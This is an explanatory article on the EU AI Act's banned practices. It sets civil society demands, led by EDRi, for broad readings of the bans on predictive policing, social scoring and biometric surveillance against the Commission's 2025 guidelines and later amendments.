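# EDRi's call for broad readings of the EU AI Act's bans, and what the Commission's guidelines did with it

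## What did the Commission ask, and what did EDRi answer?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems, and Article 5 bans a handful of practices altogether. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In late 2024 the European Commission's AI Office asked companies, authorities and the public what official guidelines on Article 5 should explain. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations, called for broad readings of the bans on biometric surveillance, predictive policing and emotion recognition.

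Article 5 originally contained eight bans, lettered (a) to (h):

- (a) manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm;
- (b) exploiting weaknesses that stem from age, disability or social and economic situation, again with significant harm;
- (c) social scoring, meaning the rating of people by behaviour or characteristics in a way that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
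- (d) individual crime prediction, meaning estimates of the risk that a particular person will commit a crime, with some exceptions;
- (e) untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases;
- (f) emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- (g) biometric categorisation, meaning the use of bodily data to infer sensitive traits such as race or religion, with some exceptions;
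- (h) real-time remote biometric identification (RBI), such as live facial recognition, in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with some exceptions.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, as the legal writer Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

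The AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on these bans, and it did so on 4 February 2025. The guidelines are not binding. In its notice, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission described them as its own interpretation and left the authoritative one to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A national regulator or judge may disagree with the guidelines, but only the Court of Justice can replace them with a binding interpretation, and only when a case reaches it. Until then, the guidelines are the closest thing to an official answer. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, based its own overview of the bans, *Prohibited practices*, on them, and a company lawyer who has to clear a product for release will probably start with them too.

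### The consultation

The consultation was an online questionnaire, in English only, that ran from 13 November to 11 December 2024. Respondents could skip questions that did not concern them. The questionnaire had 88 questions, according to *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank that analysed the answers under a contract with the Commission. The first 21 were about the respondents themselves, and the rest dealt with the definition of an AI system and with the bans.

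In the questions on manipulation, for example, respondents first ticked the elements of the ban they thought unclear and explained why. Then they named AI systems that they thought met every element of the ban, and finally systems they were unsure about. The AI Office told them that the AI Act had already settled the legal concepts. The office wanted practical examples, as the European Commission (2024) also said in its launch notice.

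Respondents were much surer that the ban on manipulation was unclear than of what it covered. CEPS counted 204 who wanted "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" explained, and only 28 who ticked "none of the above". Only 26.4% said they knew of a concrete system that met every element of the ban, while 34.7% said they did not and 38.9% left the question blank.

CEPS gives no overall total in its summary, but its country figures imply 383 responses. They divide as follows:

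| Type of respondent | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Other industry organisations | 20.9% |
| Providers of AI systems | 15.1% |
| Civil society organisations | 14.1% |
| Others | 13.3% |
| Deployers (users) of AI systems | 11.2% |
| Academia | 10.7% |
| Public authorities | 8.1% |
| Citizens | 5.7% |

Industry bodies, providers and deployers made up 47.2% of respondents, and CEPS warned that the consultation may not fully represent the people whom AI systems affect most. Civil society submitted about 54 responses. These counts are a poor measure of how many organisations each group represents, since 18.4% of respondents answered for several organisations, and a federation with hundreds of members counts the same as a single start-up.

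### EDRi's path to the joint statement

EDRi had campaigned on the law from its first draft. Its August 2021 submission, *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), built on an earlier position paper, "Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance". By May 2024 the text was final. EDRi's guide for activists, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), called the bans "full of holes" and far short of the full ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces that EDRi had wanted.

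The guide mostly covered what campaigners could still do. Member states could pass stricter national laws on facial recognition, people could file complaints, and organisations could go to court. The first opportunity on EDRi's list, marked "NOW", was to influence the guidelines and similar EU-level documents. EDRi expected the Commission to put every draft guideline out for public consultation, which would have let campaigners argue over specific wording.

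No public copy of any questionnaire answers from EDRi itself has been found. Two of its allies, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and Access Now, filed answers on the closing day and published them as ECNL's *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024) and Access Now's *Multi-stakeholder consultation for Commission guidelines* (2024). The two sets share whole sentences on the definition of an AI system, so the groups evidently worked together, but that does not make either set EDRi's.

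EDRi stated its position on the guidelines in a joint statement of January 2025, *Human rights and justice must be at the heart*. The AI Act civil society coalition wrote it with #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition that works on surveillance and migration. Four individuals and 23 organisations signed it, including EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now and ECNL. The consultation had closed by then, so the statement was an open letter rather than a formal response, and EDRi presented it as an open letter in the announcement on its site, *European Commission guidelines on the AI Act implementation must center human rights*.

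The signatories wanted the definition of an AI system to include simple software. They made detailed requests on six of the eight bans, leaving out those on manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. They also wanted human rights law, above all the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, to be the "central guiding basis" for applying the whole Act.

### Should the bans be read broadly?

The joint statement makes its general demand in one sentence, saying that the bans have a preventive purpose and so "must be interpreted broadly in the context of harm prevention". The signatories did not spell out their argument, but it can be inferred. European courts interpret a law by its purpose as well as its wording. In the preamble to the AI Act, lawmakers described the banned practices as contrary to human dignity, equality and the rights in the Charter. If the aim is to keep such systems out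 of use, a reading that allows them until somebody proves harm defeats that aim, especially when the people affected may never learn that software has assessed them.

Article 52(1) of the Charter requires any limit on a protected right to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate. ECNL relied on that article in its answers on the AI-system definition, and concluded that whoever claims an exemption should have to show that it applies. The same reasoning, applied to Article 5, would mean reading the exceptions narrowly.

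This argument has a gap. A preventive rule should apply before harm occurs, but that does not determine how much the rule covers. For example, a speed limit of 50 is preventive, but that is not a reason to read it as 40.

The argument against broad readings is that they would lead companies to give up lawful products along with unlawful ones. The maker of a high-risk system can keep it on the market by testing it, documenting it and adding human oversight, but a banned system must be withdrawn. With fines of up to 7% of turnover, a cautious company will avoid anything that an unclear ban might cover. Many of the respondents whose answers CEPS summarised had similar fears. They asked for a clear border between lawful persuasion and prohibited manipulation, so that ordinary targeted advertising would stay legal, and they worried that a loose reading of "reasonable likelihood" of harm would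 lead to overregulation. Respondents also said that small firms would struggle to comply without practical help.

The Charter also gives grounds for reading the bans narrowly. It protects the freedom to conduct a business, and it requires the law to define an offence before anyone is punished for it. Courts extend that second principle to administrative fines severe enough to count as punishment. A company should therefore be able to tell what is banned from the statute itself, without relying on a broader reading that the Commission publishes later.

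The hardest objection to answer is that the Commission cannot change Article 5 through guidelines. The European Parliament and the member states' governments negotiated the article's wording, including its exceptions, over three years. The Commission acknowledged in a review of the bans, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), that only a legislative amendment can modify the article. The Court of Justice could also reject guidelines that stretched the text and undo every decision that relied on them. Systems that fall outside the bans may still be subject to the high-risk rules and data protection law.

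Legal certainty is a weaker objection to broad readings than it looks, because a ban can be both broad and clear. Guidelines that name a particular welfare or policing system as banned would be both. Whether a reading goes beyond the statute is a separate question that has to be answered for each demand. The signatories seem to have recognised this limit. They repeated their call for a full ban on retrospective remote biometric identification (RBI), which identifies people from recordings, but they asked only that the guidelines interpret the words separating it from live use more strictly.

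Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) calls for a "proportionate" interpretation that serves fundamental rights and safety alongside innovation and legal certainty. The Commission thereby rejects breadth as the starting point, without ruling out a wide reading of any given ban.

### Complaints about the process

The joint statement also criticised the Commission's consultation process, citing no advance notice, too little time, no published draft, a lack of accessible formats, tight character limits and questions that were "at times leading".

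Most of the criticism of the consultation holds up. The European Commission announced in its launch notice that the consultation would be "active later today", and gave respondents four weeks. The form allowed 1,500 characters, perhaps 230 words, for each written answer on the definition of an AI system. EDRi had expected in its guide that the Commission would release a draft for comment, but it never did. The bans were about to apply, so time was short, but the Commission was partly responsible for the rush because it opened the questionnaire three and a half months after the law came into force.

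The charge of leading questions is narrower than it sounds. The signatories' example was Question 2, which asked for software that does *not* fall under the definition of an AI system but had no counterpart for software that does. The question was slanted, but respondents could still object to it, and ECNL and Access Now both did so in the answer box. In the part on manipulation, the AI Office asked directly for systems that met every element of the ban.

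### What has changed since

On 4 February 2025 the European Commission approved the content of the draft guidelines but did not formally adopt them, because translation into all the official languages would take time. It formally adopted them in July 2025, according to the Italian law site BioDiritto in *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). BioDiritto adds that the Commission may update the text based on experience. No revised version appears to have followed by early December 2026.

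The Commission must assess every year whether Article 5, which lists the bans, needs amending, and it delivered the first review on 20 May 2026. It set two conditions for a new ban. The practice must undermine EU values or Charter rights without falling under the current list, and other EU law must not already address it. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need for change. Of the 547 people and organisations that answered a public consultation in mid-2025, slightly more than 10% proposed further bans.

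Some of those proposals were close to EDRi's concerns, but they made little progress. Several respondents wanted a ban on emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for one because it lacked empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient, and it put the subject on a list for monitoring. This is nearly the reverse of the preventive argument, since it requires evidence before a ban. Such evidence was also hard to provide at the time, as the rules for enforcing Article 5 were not due to apply until 2 August 2026, and member states cited the lack of practical experience as a reason to leave the list of bans unchanged.

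The Commission did find one gap in the bans. Its staff reviewed 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, some of which involved systems that generate sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. The Commission kept to the wording of the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, and concluded that neither covers these systems because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

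Lawmakers were already working on an amendment through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package that amends EU digital laws. Both Parliament and the member states' governments wanted it to include the new ban. AlgorithmWatch, which signed the joint statement, backed the addition in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026). The Omnibus was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It adds two points to Article 5 that have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material.

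The new rule is drafted in more detail than most of the original bans. According to Jarovsky, a provider breaks it if the system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and reasonable safeguards are missing. Deployers (those who use the system) are liable only if they use it for that purpose. The February 2025 guidelines predate both additions, so they do not explain them.

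## Are simple risk-scoring systems in policing and welfare covered?

Every ban in Article 5 applies to "AI systems", so none of them covers software that falls outside the Act's definition. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Most of the disagreement is about the word "infers". Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and from systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". This distinction matters in policing and welfare, where a tool that ranks people by risk may be little more than a weighted checklist.

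### Should simple software count as AI?

The signatories of the joint statement wanted the Act to cover simple software because they feared that developers could avoid the law by rebuilding an AI system as a rule-based one with the same function and risks. ECNL and Access Now had made this argument in their own questionnaire answers, citing TREPAN, a method for turning a trained neural network into a decision tree (a branching series of simple tests). ECNL wanted regulators to presume that the Act covers every algorithmic or predictive system. Liberties, a European network of civil liberties groups, argued similarly in *Maximizing Fundamental Rights Protections in the AI Act* (2025) that any ability to infer should be enough for a system to be covered, and that its possible effects should count for more than its technique.

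The signatories' example was SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch government system that combined data from different public bodies to flag possible welfare fraud. They said it seemed simple and explainable but had devastating consequences, especially for racialised people and those with a migrant background. A court in The Hague ruled SyRI unlawful in 2020, partly because the state had not disclosed its risk model, which makes it hard to call the system explainable. The signatories' broader point still holds, because a false suspicion of fraud does the same damage however simple the system that produced it.

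Industry groups wanted a much narrower definition of AI. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) argued in its *AI Act consultation definition of AI system and prohibited practices* (2024) that linear regression, logistic regression and decision trees are not AI. Logistic regression is a long-established statistical method that converts weighted factors into a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default. According to AFME, people choose the inputs to these models, the structure stays fixed after training, and the same data always produce the same result. AFME also argued that the models are easy to understand, so they do not raise the same concerns as more advanced systems. The marketing federation FEDMA, in its *Response to the consultation* (2024), similarly contrasted learning-based processes with static, hard-coded rules.

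Some of AFME's tests would exclude far too much, because a large neural network can also stay fixed after training and give the same answer to the same input. AFME also proposed replacing "may" with "does" in "may exhibit adaptiveness", which would amend the statute. But ECNL's presumption also fits the text poorly, since lawmakers used recital 12 to exclude some software.

### What the Commission decided, and what it means for SyRI

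The Commission answered in a separate document, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Under these guidelines, the autonomy and adaptiveness criteria exclude very few systems. A system that needs a person to enter the data is still autonomous enough if it then produces an output by itself, and learning after deployment is optional. Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends mainly on whether it can infer, which the Commission judges largely by how developers built it.

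Machine learning and approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge both count as AI under the Act. The Commission's examples of machine learning include fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions. An example of the logic-based approach is an early medical expert system that applies rules taken from doctors to a patient's symptoms.

The Commission places these kinds of software outside the definition:

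- systems that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation;
- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database or using an ordinary spreadsheet;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by preset rules;
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

None of this works as an automatic list, and the Commission wants each system assessed on its own architecture and functions.

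Because the Commission considers how a system was built, the rebuilding loophole is smaller than the signatories feared. The Commission describes basic data processing as involving no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". A decision tree that a developer extracts from a neural network is a product of machine learning, so the conversion should not take it outside the Act. The case is harder when a team studies old case files, lists risk factors and assigns each one a weight by hand. People have then defined all the rules, yet the scores may closely resemble those of a trained model.

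The guidelines are least clear about regression. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The legal blog Data Protection Report, in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), thought this could be very significant because lenders often use regression to assess credit risk. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), argued that the exclusion covers only optimisation and that logistic regression used for decisions about people remains within the Act.

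ICCL's reading is better, because the Commission's examples in this part are physics simulations and satellite bandwidth, which are very different from deciding who gets a benefit. The Commission also contrasts improving computing performance with adjusting a decision-making model. But an agency that wants to keep its regression model out of the Act can quote paragraph 42, and a regulator would have to argue from context that the Act applies.

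ICCL also objected to some of the Commission's reasons. One is that long-established use can indicate basic data processing, although a method's age does not show whether it infers. Another is that a system falls outside the definition if a basic statistical rule could match its performance. Taken literally, that could exempt a fraud score because it predicts badly. The Commission probably did not intend this, since its examples are simple averages, but the sentence covers "all machine-based systems". ICCL was criticising the Commission's draft of 6 February 2025, but the final version of 29 July 2025 still contains the passages it quoted.

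Whether SyRI would count as an AI system therefore depends on its design:

- If it learned patterns from past fraud cases, it would count, like the fraud detection systems among the Commission's examples.
- If it drew conclusions from the encoded knowledge of fraud investigators, it would probably count as an expert system.
- If it only checked records against fixed criteria, such as unusually low water use at an address, it would look like a database filter, and none of the bans would apply.

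The signatories wanted coverage to depend on a system's potential harm, but the Commission kept a test based on the technique the system uses. This puts the people affected at a disadvantage. While SyRI was running, for example, nobody outside the government could have applied that test reliably, because the risk model was secret.

### When is predicting crime banned?

If software counts as AI, Article 5(1)(d) restricts its use "to assess or predict the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence". The restriction applies only when the assessment is "based solely" on profiling the person or on judging their personality and other traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. Recital 42's examples of traits include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

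The article exempts AI that supports a human assessment of somebody's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

The scope of the ban on crime prediction depends on the word "solely". Access Now and Liberties both asked whether it applies to assessments of personality traits as well as to profiling. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply it to both, which is the narrower reading of the ban. If "solely" had applied only to profiling, any use of personality traits to predict crime might have been unlawful, whatever else the police took into account.

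Under the Commission's guidelines, a police force cannot avoid the ban by adding a token variable to a personality profile, because any other element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". Facts established beforehand are the main element that could meet this standard. In one of the Commission's examples, police already suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because of their verified conversations about buying weapons on the dark web. An AI system that then combines location predictions with number-plate data on the suspects' vehicles is lawful under Article 5. A system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status is prohibited.

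In a less reassuring example, a judge decides whether to detain an accused person before trial with help from a risk tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases and on factors such as age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. The Commission puts this tool outside the ban because it supports a judge's assessment of whether there are valid grounds for detention. Yet several of the tool's inputs are the sort of characteristics that recital 42 warns about. The tool's lawfulness depends on the judge's own reasoning, and it is hard to know how much judges still reason for themselves once they have seen a risk score.

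Access Now had raised this problem, asking for the ban to apply whenever a system's output plays a "determining role" and saying that mere suspicion should not qualify as an objective fact. It cited Amsterdam's Top400, a list of people considered at risk of offending, whose indicators included having changed primary school at least three times. Access Now also wanted an independent supervisory authority to approve each use of the exception. Liberties asked for a body such as a judge to verify the facts.

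The European Commission did not add an approval requirement. In its view, a reasonable suspicion normally means that a person has already made an assessment based on objective facts. To guard against excessive trust in the software, it relies on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require competent human overseers who can interpret the output and stop the system.

### ProKid, administrative offences and crime maps

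The joint statement named ProKid, a Dutch police system that dates from 2011 and scores children and young people. According to Access Now, it predicts how likely a child is to appear in a police register in connection with a crime. As a result, police monitored children and their families and referred them to youth care and child protection services. The signatories wanted the Commission to specify that predicting that someone will appear in a police register counts as predicting crime.

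The guidelines gave them most of what they asked for. The Commission describes a police tool that scores children partly on their relationships, so a sibling's or friend's high score can raise a child's own. The police then register the children, carry out extra checks and refer them to youth services. The Commission considers such a tool "likely" to fall under the ban. The guidelines do not name ProKid, but the tool they describe closely resembles it.

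The example leaves open whether predicting registration counts as predicting offending. The imagined tool predicts "future violent and property offending", whereas ProKid predicted registration. A police force could argue that registration is an administrative event and that a child can be registered without having committed an offence. The better answer is probably that predicting registration does count, because police want the prediction only as a substitute for predicting offending, but the Commission did not say so.

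The signatories had less success on administrative matters. They wanted the ban to include predictions of behaviours that "are criminalised and have criminal law and administrative consequences". This could mean criminal behaviour that also has administrative consequences, which the article already covers, or it could include administrative offences, which go beyond the words "criminal offence". In any case, the AI Office had already excluded administrative offences in the questionnaire.

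The final guidelines keep that exclusion. But "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law, so an offence can count as criminal even if a member state calls it administrative. Courts also consider factors such as the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

The distinction still leaves tax and welfare agencies considerable room to use risk-scoring tools. The Commission says the ban will normally cover a tool that searches all tax returns for potential criminal offences using traits such as dual nationality and number of children. A tool that looks for tax "irregularities" in an administrative investigation falls outside the ban, even if the investigation may turn up evidence of crime. Nearly identical software could therefore be inside or outside the ban, depending on how the agency describes its purpose. For welfare fraud, the result would depend on national law and the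 penalties involved.

Place-based prediction is also outside the ban. A map that shows where burglaries are likely, and helps police decide where to patrol, does not assess a particular person. The signatories accepted this limit of the article, though they plainly disliked it. The Commission added that a system counts as person-based once it uses a neighbourhood's risk score to profile somebody who lives there, and the ban then applies if the assessment rests solely on profiling. The ban does not cover officers who patrol a high-scoring street and stop more of its residents, as long as no system scores the residents themselves.

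### Do the bans reach migration control?

The most ambitious demand concerned ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visa-exempt visitors. Access Now described how ETIAS compares applicants with risk profiles for irregular migration, security and public health. The profiles draw on data such as past rates of overstaying and refusal, and use characteristics including nationality and education.

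The signatories argued that if being in a country irregularly, or being classed as a security risk, counts as criminal activity, then a system that predicts it is predicting crime. They then asked for a ban on ETIAS risk assessments without repeating that condition. The argument is reasonable where national law makes irregular entry or stay a crime. The request for a ban is much harder to fit into the article, because a traveller who presents a health risk has not committed an offence, and not everyone whom a border authority considers a security concern has committed one.

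The European Commission never mentions ETIAS in the part of its guidelines on crime prediction. The closest it comes is a discussion of *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case in which the Court of Justice examined the automated screening of air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The court required officers to review each match individually, using objective criteria, to find false positives and prevent discrimination. The Commission says this may help explain what "human assessment" means in the AI Act. This reading offers some protection, but it could also be used to defend ETIAS, which passes flagged applications to human officers. That defence would be incomplete, because the exception in Article 5(1)(d) also requires facts linked to a crime before the AI system is used.

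The Commission does address migration in its guidance on social scoring. In one example, an authority analyses data over time from cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp to judge whether particular people may abscond. The Commission says the ban "may apply" if the remaining conditions are met. Elsewhere it says the ban does not affect AI systems that use data from refugee camps, such as "behavioural compliance", for decisions about resettlement or employment. It reasons that the data are relevant and that migration law must ensure fair treatment.

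The guidelines assert this relevance without arguing for it. A refugee's obedience to camp rules may have little to do with their need for resettlement or their ability to do a job, and people in a camp have almost no way to avoid being observed. For the signatories, who had specifically asked for the ban to cover social scoring in migration procedures, this is one of the worst examples in the guidelines.

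### Does the ban on social scoring cover welfare systems?

The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) is more likely to affect welfare agencies. It applies only if the scoring uses data covering a period of time and leads to bad treatment that is either unjustified or disproportionate, or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

This ban does not contain the word "solely", so it may still apply when a welfare officer takes part in the decision, provided the AI output plays a sufficiently important role. The affected person does not have to prove damage. Being singled out for an extra fraud inspection counts as unfavourable treatment.

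The joint statement asked for broad readings of the main terms, citing two welfare cases. In Denmark, an automated system had treated "unusual living arrangements" as a sign of possible fraud, and the signatories wanted "social behaviour" to include such indicators. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a risk system had used postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity or poverty, so the signatories wanted "personal characteristics" to include such proxy data. They also wanted limits on what counts as data from a related context, so that agencies could not merge databases freely.

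On the first two requests the European Commission largely agreed. It calls social behaviour "a broad term", and its list of personal characteristics includes address, family situation, household members and income. It does not use the word "proxy", but a postcode is part of an address. Several of its examples of banned practices also come close to the cases that campaigners had raised:

- A tax authority selects returns for inspection using relevant data such as income, together with unrelated data such as taxpayers' social habits or internet connections.
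- A welfare agency estimates the likelihood of fraud from a spouse's nationality, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work.
- A tax authority looks for child benefit fraud using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops payments and demands money back.

The last of these is recognisably the Dutch scandal, which the Commission cites in a footnote as a similar example. In the same footnote, the Commission mentions the ruling against SyRI but does not discuss whether SyRI would meet the definition of an AI system.

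The Danish case is less certain because both officials and claimants could rely on the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines allow agencies to look for fraud using lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit, and living arrangements can determine how much a household should receive. But they also give the example of a fraud check on student housing grants in which family status did "not seem relevant". An agency would be in a stronger position checking a specific fact, such as whether two people share a home, than scoring families for being unusual.

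The limits on combining data are weaker than the signatories wanted. Under the guidelines, scoring is more likely to be lawful where legislation specifies which data are relevant, so a government can strengthen its legal case by passing a detailed law. EU law and the proportionality requirement still apply, and SyRI, which had a statute, shows that having one does not guarantee that a system is lawful. Claimants may get more help from the requirement that, when a regulator investigates, the provider and the deployer demonstrate that the scoring is justified and explain which data they used. Access Now had asked for the burden of proof to fall on the authorities.

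Many tools that escape both bans are still subject to the high-risk rules. The Commission's guidelines suggest that complying with these rules can help keep a scoring system from becoming unlawful social scoring. But *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Bristows, explains that most of the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The bans still apply, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe. Until December 2027, police and welfare tools that fall just outside Article 5 will be subject mostly to data protection law, equality law and national procedural rules, without the requirements for trained overseers and risk controls on which the Commission's reasoning partly depends.

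## How far do the bans on live facial recognition and face scraping reach?

The ban in Article 5(1)(h) covers only "real-time" remote biometric identification (RBI), such as live facial recognition, in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The other seven original bans also stop companies from selling the systems, but this one binds only the police and those who act for them. Other uses, such as searching old recordings or identifying people with a shop's own cameras, fall under the high-risk rules and data protection law.

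### What counts as remote identification by the police

Remote biometric identification (RBI) means finding out who somebody is by comparing their face, gait, voice or another bodily feature with a reference database, without their active involvement. The ban does not cover checking a traveller's face against their passport photo, which is verification, or scanning faces to let staff into a power plant. Paragraph 302 of the European Commission's guidelines says that following a suspect to see where they go can count as identification, because one of the exceptions to the ban refers to locating suspects.

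A publicly accessible space is any physical place that an undetermined number of people can enter, even if they need a ticket. Shops, stadiums and railway stations normally qualify, whoever owns them. Websites, prisons and border control areas do not. The boundary was unclear enough that 17 members of the European Parliament sent the Commission a written question, *Clarification of Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues, 2024), asking it to explain.

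In its 2024 guide, EDRi welcomed the generally broad definition of publicly accessible spaces but strongly opposed excluding borders and migration detention centres from it. The Commission interprets the border exclusion fairly narrowly. At an airport, the exclusion covers the area where officers check passports, but the common areas of the terminal still count as public. The street leading to a border crossing is normally public too.

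"Law enforcement" includes private bodies that act on behalf of the police, under their instructions and supervision, such as a transport company that provides security at their request. The ban does not cover a bank that looks for fraudsters on its own behalf.

EDRi and the Commission disagree about whether the AI Act bans private use of RBI. According to EDRi's guide, the Act already prohibited RBI by anyone other than the police. The Commission says in paragraph 291 that uses outside Article 5(1)(h) are high-risk, and are lawful under the Act if they meet its requirements. A supermarket still cannot freely scan its customers, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids most processing of biometric data to identify people, and Article 5(1)(h) leaves that rule intact. A complaint against the supermarket would therefore probably have to rely on the GDPR.

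### The exceptions and the argument over them

Police may use live RBI where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
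- locating or identifying a person suspected of one of 16 types of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

Police use of live facial recognition is illegal unless the member state has passed a law that allows some or all of these exceptions. The police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system, and get authorisation for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case they can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours.

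The case for the exceptions is strongest when time is short. In one of the Commission's examples, a kidnapper is believed to be moving a child by car, and police may use live recognition to look for the child if they limit the search to a defined area and period. In another, a man with a knife is running around a park looking for people to attack. Searching recordings the next day would be useless in either case, and the Commission points out that the Charter obliges governments to protect life. But the Commission also says police may not use live recognition to identify a shoplifter.

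EDRi wanted a full ban on biometric mass surveillance, its term for using people's biometric data to watch them in an untargeted or arbitrarily targeted way. Its objection applies even to the search for a kidnapped child, because the cameras have to scan everyone who passes. EDRi argued that scanning a whole public can never be strictly necessary and proportionate. It also cited trials in London in which the technology was right only about 19% of the time and repeatedly misidentified people, especially Black men. Better software could fix the errors, but it would still have to scan everyone.

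EDRi also feared that the exceptions would help to legalise live facial recognition in public. According to the guide, no EU country had explicitly allowed the practice, and the Act could become a "blueprint" for it. The Commission answers in paragraph 326 of its guidelines that the exceptions are not in themselves a legal basis.

That is legally correct, and a country that passes no law allowing live recognition keeps the full ban. The danger EDRi described is mainly political. A government that wants live recognition can now present it as approved by the EU, and once the police have bought cameras for kidnapping cases, only legal limits prevent them from using the same cameras for other purposes. EDRi therefore urged campaigners to oppose these national laws, and saw signs of support in Austria and Germany.

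### Exports, posters and the 24-hour rule

In the joint statement, EDRi and the other signatories made three narrower demands about live RBI.

EDRi wanted the ban on live facial recognition to cover the development of systems for export. Its statement gives no reason, but an obvious one is that if the EU considers a practice too dangerous for its own streets, it can hardly justify letting European firms equip foreign police forces for it. However, the text of the Act goes against this reading. The Commission notes in paragraph 11 of its guidelines that this ban applies only to use. A company may develop a live system and even sell it to a police force in the EU, and the police force breaks the law only if it uses the system unlawfully.

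Extending the ban to sales would still not have covered exports, because the Act defines "placing on the market" as supply on the EU market (paragraph 12). The Act also doesn't apply to development before a system is placed on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, such as testing facial recognition on volunteers at a street carnival. The signatories could get what they wanted only if the Act were amended.

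The demand about posters was more successful. Because RBI covers only identification without people's "active involvement", the signatories worried that police would put up a poster or hand out flyers and then claim that everyone in the area was actively involved. The Commission rules this out in paragraph 306. People must "step actively and consciously" in front of a camera set up for that purpose, and telling them about the cameras is not enough. Passengers are actively involved when they approach a sensor to use a biometric metro ticket, but not when they walk under a ceiling camera. Under paragraph 308, body cameras capable of RBI count as remote when officers film a demonstration of hundreds of people without a particular target.

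Finally, the signatories demanded that identification count as retrospective only if at least 24 hours have passed since the police captured the images. Under the Act, real-time identification happens without "significant delay" and includes "limited short delays", so that police cannot escape the ban by waiting a moment. The Act sets no time limit, and in paragraph 310 of its guidelines the Commission declines to set one, calling instead for a case-by-case assessment. As a general rule, it treats a delay as significant if the person has probably left the place where the police captured the data.

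Suppose that police film a protest and run the footage through a face database. Whether the ban applies depends on where the protesters are by then:

| When police run the search | The Commission's test | The 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes later, with the crowd still in the square | Real-time | Real-time |
| Ten minutes later, after a march has passed the camera | Unclear | Real-time |
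| Three hours later, when everyone has gone home | Retrospective | Real-time |
| Two days later | Retrospective | Retrospective |

The Commission's test clearly settles three of the four cases, but the march is harder. If "the place" is the street corner where the camera stands, each marcher leaves it within a minute, and almost any search becomes retrospective. If it is the whole route, a search made during the march is still live. The second reading is better, though a police lawyer could still defend the first. The Commission describes real-time systems as tools for reacting quickly and tracking people's movements (paragraph 311), and police who identify marchers during the march can do both. The Commission also says that secretly photographing somebody with a phone and immediately searching a database may break the ban, "depending on the circumstances".

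A 24-hour rule would have removed this doubt, but it is hard to call a whole day a "short" delay. It would also have made police investigating an assault too minor for the exceptions wait until the next day to search their recordings, even if the attacker was still nearby. A limit of an hour or two would have been easier to reconcile with the text and would have covered the march.

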